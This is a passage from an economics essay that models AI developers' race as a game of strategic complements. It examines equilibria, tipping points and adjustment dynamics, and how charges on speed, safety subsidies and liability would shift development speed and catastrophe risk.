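The reversal also fails for three developers whose speeds are all substitutes. Reversing the scale for one developer makes its action a complement to the other two developers' actions, but those two remain substitutes for each other. The reversal can also fail for two developers if the race is uneven. In Gan's model, the leader may speed up when the laggard does, while the laggard slows down when the leader speeds up. No choice of scale then makes each developer's action increase with the other's.

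Gan's version with open publication is an extreme case of substitutes. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each wants the same total amount of research, so it cuts its own by one unit for every unit a rival adds. A charge on one developer would shift research to the others and leave the total unchanged, as long as they had the capacity to do it.

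### Evidence from what developers say and do

Economists have tested for complementarity in other industries by studying how firms respond to one another. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues (2019), which found strong complementarity in large firms' prices and none in small firms' prices. A similar split between leading and trailing AI developers would fit Gan's model.

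The useful evidence is how one developer responds when another changes speed for reasons specific to that other developer. Observing that developers speed up at the same time is not enough, because cheaper chips would make them all faster even if none paid attention to the others.

Public statements come closest to showing complementarity when they are conditional on what other developers do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that within nine hours of Amodei's September call for slower development, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed it. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would depend on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments. He also argued that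 if Chinese projects did not slow, US companies could slow by no more than their lead. On that reasoning, slower Chinese projects would leave US companies more room to slow down, as complementarity predicts.

But a willingness to slow down together is weak evidence about best responses. Suppose each unit of speed in the running example earned a constant reward of 1, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would prefer stopping together (a payoff of 0 each) to racing at full speed (−1.5 each), so they would sign a binding agreement to stop. But neither would slow down just because the other had. The developers in the substitutes example would also sign, since their equilibrium without a charge gives each about −1.11. An offer to slow down if others do is therefore compatible with complements, substitutes and a prisoner's dilemma, as is the pressure not to slow down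 alone that *Pacing the Frontier* describes.

A company that expects regulation also has reason to sound cooperative in its statements, whatever its best response is. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose the proposal as a bid for "regulatory capture".

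Written safety frameworks might be more informative, because a company has to decide in advance what it will do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and notes that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. A clause that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them would be evidence of complementarity in safeguards, but looser safeguards need not mean faster research. The developer could also depart from a voluntary clause when the time came.

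In November, Amodei made a more direct claim about speed, writing that for a leading company "being ahead also accelerates the field". If rivals go faster because a leader shows them what works or threatens their market, their marginal return to speed has risen. His claim is an informed observer's judgement about the direction of the response. It doesn't cover the size of the response or whether trailing developers respond in the same way.

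Developers' actions are better evidence than their words, but their recent actions are hard to interpret. After Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI was following Anthropic on a safety practice, not on speed, and both were under the same public pressure. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Rivals' reactions to the pause will be worth watching, but a company can hold back releases while its research continues at full speed, and rivals might also slow down because they share Anthropic's worries. A power failure or chip shortage that hit only one developer would be a cleaner test, because it would slow that developer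 without giving the others a new reason for caution.

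## Equilibria between the extremes and the path after a policy change

Even when speeds are strategic complements, a policy can move an equilibrium between the fastest and the slowest in the direction opposite to the one intended. In the running example, a charge of 0.048 on speed raises the middle equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.6. Later results show that a race at half speed would still slow down after the charge, rather than speed up, as long as developers respond to what their rivals have actually been doing.

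### The middle equilibrium as a tipping point

At the middle equilibrium, each developer goes at 0.5 only because its rival does. Once both face the charge, each developer's best response to a rival at 0.5 is only 0.452. For a common speed to be an equilibrium, the reward per unit of speed must now equal the marginal cost of speed plus the charge. As the common speed rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward per unit rises by 0.148 and marginal cost rises by 0.1. The difference of 0.048 equals the charge, so 0.6 is the new middle equilibrium.

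But nothing pushes the developers from 0.5 up to 0.6. Suppose they follow best-response dynamics, a process in which developers repeatedly switch to their best response to the others' latest speeds. From 0.5, both slow down:

0.5 → 0.452 → 0.380 → 0.276 → 0.138 → 0.004 → 0

Speed first drops by 0.048, the amount of the charge. The second drop is 0.072 because the best response has a slope of about 1.5 in this range, meaning each developer slows by about 1.5 times as much as its rival just did. The race eventually settles at the slowest equilibrium.

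An equilibrium is stable if developers who start close to it return to it. With two identical developers, it is stable if the slope of the best response there is below 1 and unstable if the slope is above 1. At the new middle equilibrium, 0.6, the slope is 1.44, so if both developers start 0.01 below it, they will be about 0.014 below after one round and 0.021 after two. At the new fastest equilibrium, 0.942, the slope is about 0.33, so a small gap shrinks by about two-thirds each round. With more than two identical developers, stability depends on how strongly each responds when all its rivals change speed together.

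The middle equilibrium is therefore a tipping point. The table shows where best-response dynamics lead when both developers start at the same speed:

| Starting speed | Final speed without a charge | Final speed with a charge of 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.942 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.942 |

The rise in the middle equilibrium helps the policy because it widens the range of starting speeds from which the race slows to 0. Without the charge, two developers at 0.55 would accelerate to full speed.

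Two developers at 0.65 speed up despite the charge. After one round they are at 0.670, compared with 0.718 without the charge. Comparing the paths with and without the charge is more informative than comparing speeds before and after the policy, which might suggest that the policy had failed. If the developers start at the same speeds and move in the same order in both cases, the path with the charge is never faster than the path without it, because the charge lowers each best response and slower rivals lower it further.

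### Starting from an old equilibrium

The slowdown from 0.5 is an example of a general result. Vives and Vravosinos explain that if a policy never raises any player's marginal return to a higher action, best-response dynamics from any pre-policy equilibrium lead to an equilibrium that is no higher. This covers the middle equilibria as well as the extremes. The result assumes a supermodular game with continuous payoffs and the same condition on the policy as the original theorem.

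The argument is short if each developer always has a single best response that varies continuously with its rivals' speeds. At an old equilibrium, each developer was playing its best response without the charge. Its best response with the charge is the same or slower, so nobody speeds up in the first round. In every later round, each developer faces rivals that are no faster than before, so again nobody speeds up. Since speeds never rise and cannot fall below 0, they must settle, and continuity ensures that they do so at an equilibrium.

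The economist Federico Echenique proved a version in 2002 that allows several best responses. *Iterative Monotone Comparative Statics* (Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) sets out its assumptions. Every best response to faster rivals must be at least as fast as every best response to slower ones. Also, if rivals' speeds approach a limit and a developer's best responses to them approach a limit too, the developer's limit must be a best response to the rivals' limit. For a slowdown, it is enough that no developer has a best response above its current speed, even if the starting speeds were not an equilibrium before the policy change.

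The complementarity conditions can also be weaker. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Shannon and Milgrom (1994) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions to an optimisation problem to rise with a parameter. Increasing differences can be replaced by single crossing, which requires only that a gain from a higher speed never turns into a loss when rivals speed up. Vives and Vravosinos caution that single crossing can fail for the sum of two payoffs that each satisfy it. As in Gan's model, an analyst would therefore have to recheck the condition after adding a tax.

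Best-response dynamics are a crude account of how companies behave. Milgrom and Roberts objected that players in the model show "extreme foolishness", because their forecasts can be wrong in a regular pattern that they never notice. They proposed a much broader class of processes, called adaptive dynamics, in which players eventually stop choosing actions that made sense only against behaviour their rivals abandoned long ago. More precisely, for any date there is a later date after which every choice lies within the range of undominated responses to what players have done since the earlier date. The class includes Bayesian learning and fictitious play, in which each player uses the record of its rivals' past actions as a forecast.

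Theorem 8 of Milgrom and Roberts shows that under any such process, from any starting point, play eventually lies between the smallest and largest equilibria. That theorem alone doesn't rule out a race at 0.5 climbing to 0.942 after a charge. The result on paths from an old equilibrium is more specific, and Vives and Vravosinos report that it also holds for adaptive dynamics such as fictitious play. It also holds for gradient dynamics, in which players move gradually in whichever direction raises their payoff.

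In the running example, fictitious play slows the race more gradually than best-response dynamics do, because the older, faster speeds stay in the record and keep each developer's forecast of its rival's speed high for longer. If the record begins with both developers at 0.5, their next speeds are 0.452, 0.416 and 0.387, and they still converge to 0.

### Stability and the direction of change

The slope that makes the middle equilibrium unstable also makes it rise with the charge. At any equilibrium where both developers have the same speed, s, between 0 and 1,

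s = φ(s) − t.

Differentiating with respect to the charge gives

ds/dt = −1 / (1 − φ′(s)),

where φ′(s) is the slope of the best response. If the slope is below 1, the equilibrium is stable and a higher charge lowers it. If the slope is above 1, the equilibrium is unstable and a higher charge raises it. At 0.5, where the slope is 1.5, ds/dt is 2, so a charge of 0.048 should raise the equilibrium by about 0.096. The actual rise is 0.1, because the slope changes slightly along the way. At the new fastest equilibrium, ds/dt is about −1.5.

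Economists call this link between stability and the direction of change the correspondence principle, following Paul Samuelson's 1947 work. Echenique's 2002 paper extended it to games of strategic complements. His result concerns selections, which are rules that pick one equilibrium for each value of a parameter. In the running example, "always pick the middle equilibrium" is a continuous selection, because the middle equilibrium moves smoothly from 0.5 to 0.6 as the charge rises from 0 to 0.048.

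As Balbus and colleagues summarise the result, a continuous selection of equilibria moves in the predicted direction if and only if it picks stable equilibria. The parameter must be able to vary continuously, as a charge can but a choice between "ban" and "no ban" cannot. A continuous selection may not exist if equilibria vanish as the parameter changes.

Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, proved a weaker version, in which some selections that move the wrong way must pick unstable equilibria. The converse, that selections moving the right way pick stable equilibria, needs further regularity conditions.

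Christensen and Cornwell (2018), in *A strong correspondence principle for smooth, monotone environments*, showed that in smooth models, an equilibrium of a supermodular game responds to a parameter in the predicted direction if and only if it is exponentially stable, meaning that small gaps shrink at least as fast as some constant percentage per round. They require the equilibrium to be regular, which in the running example rules out a slope of exactly 1.

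These results can help an analyst catch a misleading prediction. Suppose the analyst observes a race at half speed, fits the running example to it and differentiates with respect to a charge. The calculation correctly shows that the equilibrium rises with the charge, but the race would not follow it, because introducing the charge would push the developers off the equilibrium. McLennan argues that experiments strongly support both the idea that adjustment towards equilibrium is natural and a related principle that extends Samuelson's to many dimensions.

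Stability is no help in choosing among equilibria if none is stable. Balbus and colleagues give the example of a joint venture in which two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Each partner receives the smaller of the two efforts and pays a cost of c per unit of its own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Each partner's best response is to match the other's effort, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium. None is stable, because when the two efforts differ, simultaneous best responses just swap them.

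If the first partner becomes more productive, so that each unit of its effort counts as τ units, with τ above 1, it needs less effort to match any given contribution by the second partner, while the second needs more effort to match the first. One best response falls and the other rises, so the usual theorem does not apply. Comparing the old equilibrium with the new ones does not settle the effect either, because output is higher in some of the new equilibria and lower in others. Balbus and colleagues instead calculate bounds on where adaptive behaviour can lead from the old equilibrium. If both efforts were initially a, total output was 2a, and in any equilibrium the partners eventually reach, it lies between 2a and 2τa, so the change in productivity never reduces output. A similar method might help with a policy that taxes one AI developer and subsidises another, though its conclusions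 would depend on the details of the race.

### Putting every new equilibrium below every old one

The results so far rely on some account of how developers adjust. *Strong comparative statics of equilibria* (Echenique and Sabarwal, 2003) avoids this by using a stronger condition. For games of strategic complements, it gives a sufficient condition for every equilibrium under a new parameter value to lie on the same side of every equilibrium under the old one. If a charge on speed meets this condition, no equilibrium after the charge is faster than any equilibrium before it, whatever the developers believe and whichever equilibrium they choose.

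To check this ordering in a particular race, it is enough to compare two equilibria. If the fastest new equilibrium is no faster than the slowest old one, then no new equilibrium is faster than any old one.

The running example fails this test with a charge of 0.048, since 0.942 is well above 0. Because its slowest equilibrium was already at 0, only a charge that removed every other equilibrium would pass. The test is easier to pass in a race whose slowest equilibrium is fairly fast. Echenique and Sabarwal also adapt a standard algorithm to calculate the smallest parameter change that satisfies their condition. They apply it to a game of network externalities, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

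### Which equilibria a race can reach

A government that knows the developers' current speeds can often rule out some equilibria even when the policy is too weak to order them all. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, shows how to find the slowest and fastest equilibria that best responses can reach from a given starting point. His proofs cover games in which finitely many players each have two actions and a unique best response in every situation. All but one of the results extend, with a small qualification, to games in which players have more than two ranked actions.

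The method uses two artificial processes. In "contagion down", only players whose best response is lower than their current action may move, and they continue until nobody wants to go lower. "Contagion up" allows only upward moves. Neary proves that contagion down followed by contagion up ends at the lowest equilibrium that players can reach by moving one at a time in any order. Running the processes in the opposite order gives the highest. No sequence of best responses can take players below the point where an initial contagion down ends or above the point where an initial contagion up ends.

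Neary's example has six players in a network. Read as a race, it has six developers that each choose slow or fast and watch only certain rivals:

- Developer 1 watches developer 6.
- Developer 2 watches developers 3, 4 and 6.
- Developer 3 watches developer 2.
- Developer 4 watches developers 2 and 5.
- Developer 5 watches developer 4.
- Developer 6 watches developers 1 and 2.

A developer goes fast if more than 60% of the rivals it watches are fast. There are four equilibria: all six developers are slow, all six are fast, only developers 1 and 6 are slow, or only developers 4 and 5 are slow.

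Suppose every developer except developer 1 starts out fast. If developer 1 moves first, it sees developer 6 going fast and speeds up, so all six are fast. If developer 6 moves first, it sees only one of its two rivals going fast and slows down, which leaves developers 1 and 6 slow. No order of moves leads to the equilibrium with everyone slow. The game's extreme equilibria are all slow and all fast, so they don't rule out any outcome here, but Neary's lower bound guarantees that at least four developers will be fast.

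If developers 1 and 3 start slow and the rest start fast, the bounds are as wide as possible, but a single move can narrow them. If developer 1 moves first, play can reach only the equilibrium with everyone fast, whereas if developer 6 moves first, play can never reach that equilibrium. Neary proves that the bounds never widen as players best respond, even if several move at once. However, some equilibria between the bounds may be unreachable. From this starting point, for example, no sequence of moves leads to the equilibrium in which only developers 4 and 5 are slow.

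Neary's theorem has a consequence for policy changes, which he does not study. If the race is at an equilibrium when a charge arrives, no developer wants to speed up, and none will want to as its rivals slow down. The upward phase therefore changes nothing, and both orders of contagion end at the same equilibrium. The race can reach only that new equilibrium, whichever developer moves first.

Suppose developers 1 and 6 are slow, the others are fast, and a policy raises the threshold for going fast from 60% to 70%. One slow rival is now enough to slow any developer that watches it. Developer 2 watches developer 6, so it slows down. Developers 3 and 4 follow, then developer 5, until all six are slow. If all six had been fast at the start, the same policy would have changed nothing.

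*On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) gives similar bounds for continuous actions when all players move at once. The result requires the lowest and highest best responses to be continuous, and Olszewski proves that no equilibria give tighter bounds. He illustrates the bounds with a version of the joint venture in which efforts run from 0 to 1. If the partners start at 0.4 and 0.6, they swap efforts every round but never leave that range. The smallest and largest equilibria are 0 and 1, so the bounds of Milgrom and Roberts do not rule out any effort level.

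In the running example with the charge, the equilibrium the developers reach depends on whether they start above or below 0.6. If both start above 0.6, they end at 0.942 in whatever order they move, and if both start below, they end at 0. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the outcome depends on who responds first. If the faster developer does, it drops to 0.168 and both end at 0. If the slower one does, it jumps to 0.924 and both end at 0.942. If they always respond at the same time, they take turns being fast and never settle.

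### When expectations change with the policy

These results about paths all assume that developers respond to speeds they have observed. A new policy could also change the speeds they expect. Suppose both developers are at 0 when a government announces the charge, and each takes the announcement as a sign that its rival is about to race. If each expects the other to go at 0.8, each chooses 0.848. Each then observes a fast rival, and further best responses take both to 0.942.

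The developers' speed has risen from 0 to 0.942 after a charge on speed was introduced. The theorem still holds, because neither extreme equilibrium has risen and the developers have instead moved from the slowest equilibrium to the fastest. The results on paths from an old equilibrium do not rule this out, because the first step was a response to a forecast rather than to the rival's past speed.

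The charge makes such a jump harder to start. The developers must share an expectation of a speed above 0.6, whereas without the charge any shared expectation above 0.5 would set off a race to full speed. A mistake by one developer could still be enough. If only developer 1 expects a rival speed of 0.8, it goes to 0.848 while developer 2 stays at 0. If developer 1 sees its mistake before developer 2 reacts, developer 1 returns to 0. If developer 2 reacts first, developer 2 speeds up to 0.890, and developer 1 then has a good reason to stay fast. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome, because the outcome depends on how the developers form their expectations, which is the subject of theories of equilibrium selection.

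## Safety subsidies

A charge on speed lowers the marginal return to speed by definition. A safety subsidy may lower it, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what the government pays for. The government could pay developers to go slower, pay for safety work whatever their speed, or support research that makes safety work more productive. Each might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but one kind of subsidy can lower the speeds in both the fastest and slowest equilibria while another raises them.

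### The sign of a subsidy

The theorem's prediction depends on how a developer's marginal return to speed changes as the subsidy grows, which is the cross-derivative of its payoff with respect to its speed and the size of the subsidy. A larger subsidy cannot make either extreme equilibrium faster if this cross-derivative is never positive, or slower if it is never negative.

Suppose a government pays each developer m for every unit of speed below 1, or m(1 − s_i). This is equivalent to a lump sum of m plus a charge of m per unit of speed, so the cross-derivative is −1. In the running example, a payment of 0.048 produces the same equilibria as a charge of 0.048. Developers prefer the payment because it gives each of them −1.393 at the fastest equilibrium instead of −1.441. But if the race is already at its slowest equilibrium, the government pays each developer 0.048 for a speed it would have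 chosen anyway. The lump sum might also attract new developers, but the theorem assumes a fixed number of them.

A government might instead offer a fixed sum to any developer that keeps its speed at or below 0.3. The theorem covers this offer too, because a larger sum never makes it more attractive to exceed that speed. But when its rival is at full speed, a developer's payoff is −1.5 at full speed and −1.745 at 0.3, so any offer below 0.245 leaves the fastest equilibrium at 1.

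Suppose the government pays g for each unit of safety work, z_i. The payment g·z_i does not depend on speed, so its cross-derivative is zero. If the amount of safety work stayed the same, neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium would move. But the payment is meant to increase safety work, which can raise or lower the return to speed. More safety work makes speed less dangerous, which encourages developers to go faster, but it may also take chips away from capability research, which slows them down.

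*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows that the source of the chips matters even for a single regulated developer. Every capability still arrives on its original date if the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, but the frontier slows if it comes from capability research. In one calibrated case, taking it from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

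Support for the productivity of safety research acts on the danger itself. The running example includes the harm that a rival's speed does to a developer, but so far it has no danger from the developer's own speed. Suppose each unit of its own speed adds danger that costs the developer h. The marginal return to speed is then φ(s_j) − h − s_i, so h works exactly like a charge. If better safety research removes a fraction q of this danger, the return becomes

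φ(s_j) − h(1 − q) − s_i,

and the cross-derivative with respect to speed and q is +h. This support can raise the extreme equilibria and cannot lower them.

| Policy | Term in the developer's payoff | Cross-derivative | Fastest and slowest equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for going slower | m(1 − s_i) | −1 | Fall or stay the same |
| Payment for safety work at any speed | g·z_i | 0 | Stay the same, unless the extra safety work changes the return to speed |
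| Support that makes safety research more productive | −h(1 − q)s_i | +h | Rise or stay the same |

### How safer technology can speed up a race

Suppose h, the danger per unit of speed, is 0.048, so the fastest equilibrium is again 0.942. If better safety research halves h, the fastest equilibrium rises to 0.974. The danger from each developer's own speed still falls by 48%, from 0.045 to 0.023. It would have fallen by 50% if the developers had not sped up, so their extra speed offsets very little of the safety gain.

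Faster development can offset far more of a subsidy's safety benefit when a race is near its tipping point. Suppose two developers are both at 0.58. With the full danger, they are below the middle equilibrium of 0.6, and best-response dynamics take them down to 0, where their speed adds no danger. With half the danger, the middle equilibrium is at 0.548, so they accelerate to 0.974, and the race is more dangerous even though the technology is safer.

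Gan's calibrated race between three labs illustrates how large the offset might be. In the baseline, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. These numbers describe a scenario based partly on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a rule makes every lab put 25% into safety, Gan finds that the labs raise their capability share to 75% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. If they had stayed at 50%, the model's formulas imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46%.

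The labs therefore develop faster and the risk falls. The rule partly succeeds at reducing risk, even though it fails to slow development.

The jump to 75% probably overstates how real developers would respond. Putting 25% of computing power into safety and 75% into capability research leaves none for customers. The labs in the model choose this split because their payoff includes no revenue from customers, but a company that depended on that revenue would reserve some computing power to serve them.

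*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's example of a safety floor, which reserves at least 25% of computing power for published safety research and at least 70% for customers. This leaves at most 5% for capability research, so the two floors together limit speed, though the safety floor alone does not.

Gan also varies the safety yield, which is how much protective knowledge a month of safety research produces. The table compares the race that results with what would happen if the labs kept their research share at 50%:

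| Safety yield, relative to the baseline | Research share in the race | Probability of catastrophe in the race | Probability if the research share stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 89.1% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 61.3% | 66.1% | 63.0% |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 44.0% | 31.6% |

At each of the higher yields, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. All of these figures come from solving the model for equilibria in which the labs choose the same share. The theorem could not have predicted the direction of the change, because with three labs and this prize, its complementarity condition holds only when the labs are exactly level.

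A lower yield also speeds up the race. At three-quarters of the baseline yield, the labs speed up to 95%, the model's maximum. The return to speed is therefore lowest at an intermediate yield, and supporting safety research can either speed up or slow down the race in this model. To explain why, we need to separate two sources of danger.

### Slower and safer are different goals

State hazard comes from existing models and accumulates while developers remain at the same level of capability. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down makes the same advance take longer, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

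Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current model carries a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month and the step to the next model adds 0.10. If the step takes 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.22 and the probability of catastrophe is about 20%. If it takes 24 months, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.34 and the probability to about 29%. The slower pace is therefore more dangerous unless the extra year of safety research cuts the cumulative hazard over the 24 months by more than 35%.

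In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the baseline share cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%, so waiting is usually worthwhile. Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the value of a month, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from delaying arrival by a month. For labs at a 50% research share, an extra month removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard because the labs know more about safety, and adds about 0.026 because they are exposed for longer, so the value of a month is about 0.08.

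If safety research produced nothing, waiting a month would only add exposure, so its value would be negative. Neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down. As the yield of safety research rises from zero, waiting becomes more valuable because labs learn more each month. Past a certain point, its value falls because safety research has already removed most of the danger. For labs at 50%, the value of waiting peaks near the baseline yield, so they race faster if the yield is either higher or lower.

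In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no risk once safety catches up with capability, faster safety progress favours only restraint, though it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

Some economists argue that faster progress usually lowers total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Moving through the same levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each one, which halves the cumulative hazard. If advanced technology eventually becomes safe, speeding up brings that safety closer. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive.

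That argument depends on safety advancing along with the rest of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety policies and tools improve over time independently of technology. The hazard at time t is A(t)/(1 + t)², where A(t) is the level of technology. If A(t) is the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A(t) is (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

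Whether paying developers to go slower reduces risk thus depends on what happens in the extra time. The payment works best if safety research can make progress on existing models. If researchers mostly learn how to make advanced systems safe by building them, a slower race produces less knowledge per month and still adds exposure. The theorem implies that the payment will not speed up the fastest or slowest equilibrium, but assessing its effect on hazard requires adding a model of hazard.

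### Choosing both speed and safety

So far, a government or a formula has fixed the amount of safety work. If developers choose it themselves, each action has two parts, and the theorem requires those parts to complement each other. To predict a race that is both slower and safer, we can define a higher action as more speed and less safety. More speed and less safety must then reinforce each other in three ways:

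- Within a developer, doing more safety work must never raise the marginal return to speed.
- Between developers, a rival that speeds up or cuts its safety work must never lower a developer's marginal return to speed.
- The same changes by a rival must never raise a developer's marginal return to safety work.

If these conditions hold, a subsidy for safety work can only make the fastest equilibrium slower and safer or leave it unchanged, and the same is true of the slowest equilibrium. Every developer does the least safety work in the fastest equilibrium and the most in the slowest.

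The condition within a developer is hard to meet, because safety work is supposed to make speed less dangerous. We can add safety work to the running example, again with invented numbers. Let developer i do z_i units of safety work, each of which removes h·s_i of danger, at a total cost of z_i²/2. If safety and capability research compete for the same chips, doing both adds a cost of k·s_i·z_i. The cross-derivative between a developer's own speed and safety work is then h − k. The condition holds if k ≥ h, meaning that competition for chips is at least as strong as the reduction in danger.

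When h = 0.048 and k = 0.2, a subsidy of 0.3 per unit of safety work increases safety work at the fastest equilibrium from 0 to 0.16 and lowers speed from 0.942 to 0.898. When k = 0, so that safety work uses none of the chips that capability work needs, the same subsidy raises speed from 0.946 to 0.965. The theorem also predicts this increase if a higher action is defined as more speed and more safety. The same subsidy can therefore speed up a race or slow it down, depending on whether safety and capability teams need the same hardware.

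Other models satisfy neither version. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning a prize is its share of total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

In the main version of the model, developer 1 wants more performance when developer 2 is safer, because the prize is more likely to survive. But developer 2 wants less safety when developer 1 performs better, because a developer that will probably lose has less reason to protect the prize. Reversing the scale for either choice flips the sign of both relationships, so one still has the wrong sign for a supermodular game.

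### Subsidising one developer or all of them

Jensen and colleagues had no theorem to rely on, so they solved for equilibria by computer and tested each claim at many combinations of parameters. They studied a subsidy that lowers the price of computing power, which a developer can use for either performance or safety.

When developers are identical, the effect of cheaper computing power on the chance of a disaster depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and let θ be the percentage by which a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster. Doubling the computing power for both raises those odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16% if θ is 1.5. In equilibrium, cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster less likely if θ is below 1 and more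 likely if it is above 1.

Subsidising a single developer can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the developer spends much of it on performance. With a large enough subsidy, its rivals can barely compete, so it can focus on safety, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. A government that tried a small subsidy first and saw risk go up could wrongly conclude that a large one would be worse. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued performance for its own sake might keep racing even after its rivals could no longer seriously compete.

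Choosing whom to subsidise is also complicated. Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies that halve one developer's price for computing power when one developer is twice as productive as the other. When θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidise the more productive developer, since widening its lead relieves the pressure to skimp on safety. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither. Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may respond by spending less on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that believes safety is difficult is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is far easier.

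The number of developers can also determine whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of doom. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at a critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than that number and to lose when there are more. In the second case they race anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they took part.

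According to UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' university, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a developer's rivals also slow down when it credibly commits to caution, which is a reason to help developers make such commitments. Strategic complements would produce this response, but an unconditional grant would not necessarily trigger it.

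A subsidy for safety work can also replace spending that would have happened without it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. The model covers everyday failures, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot, but not catastrophic risk or the choice of development speed.

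Each business has a target for the total amount of safety training and pays for whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so each business adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 50, each business cuts its own contribution to 50 and the total does not change. To raise the total, the government has to subsidise the businesses, which makes them choose a higher target. Subsidising the provider raises the total only once the provider supplies so much safety training that the businesses have stopped paying for any themselves.

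## Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. It affects the developer's choice of speed only through the expected payment, which is the damages multiplied by the probability of paying them. Higher damages therefore discourage speed only if going faster makes the developer more likely to pay.

### When higher damages discourage speed

Let D be the damages and p the probability that developer i causes harm and pays for it. Its expected liability is D × p, and going slightly faster adds

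D × ∂p/∂s_i.

The cross-derivative of a developer's payoff with respect to its speed s_i and damages is −∂p/∂s_i, where p is its chance of paying. If going faster never lowers a developer's own chance of paying, higher damages cannot raise the fastest or slowest equilibrium. Making lawsuits 10% more likely to succeed has the same effect as raising damages by 10%.

Suppose a developer in the running example has a 1% chance of causing harm at full speed, and a proportionally lower chance at lower speeds. If damages are 4.8, its expected liability is 0.048s_i. This is the same as the charge of 0.048, so the fastest equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.942.

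Liability encourages developers to speed up if going slowly is more dangerous. In the earlier example of state and step hazard, taking 24 months instead of 12 raised the probability of catastrophe from about 20% to 29%. With damages of 100, a developer therefore saves about 9 in expected damages by hurrying, and doubling the damages raises that saving to about 18. Gan shows that if the only danger comes from models already in use, and doesn't grow with capability, delay adds hazard even while safety research is making models safer.

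Liability can also weaken complementarity. If harm occurs only when two companies' systems interact, for example, p might be proportional to s_i × s_j. A faster rival then raises a developer's marginal liability, which gives the developer a reason to slow down. With the same damages, the running example would no longer be supermodular when a rival's speed is within about 0.008 of either end of the scale.

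### Models of liability in a race

The closest economic model is in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013). Several firms race to win a monopoly on a new product. Going faster costs more, and it raises the probability that the product harms a customer because it leaves less time to find defects. The winner pays the harm multiplied by a damages factor, where 1 is exact compensation and anything higher is in effect punitive damages.

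Speeds in this race are strategic complements as long as firms expect to profit from taking part. Baumann and Heine find that a higher damages factor lowers the common equilibrium speed. They assume the equilibrium is stable, which rules out a tipping point like the middle equilibrium in the running example.

They also calculate the best damages factor for the firms and their customers together:

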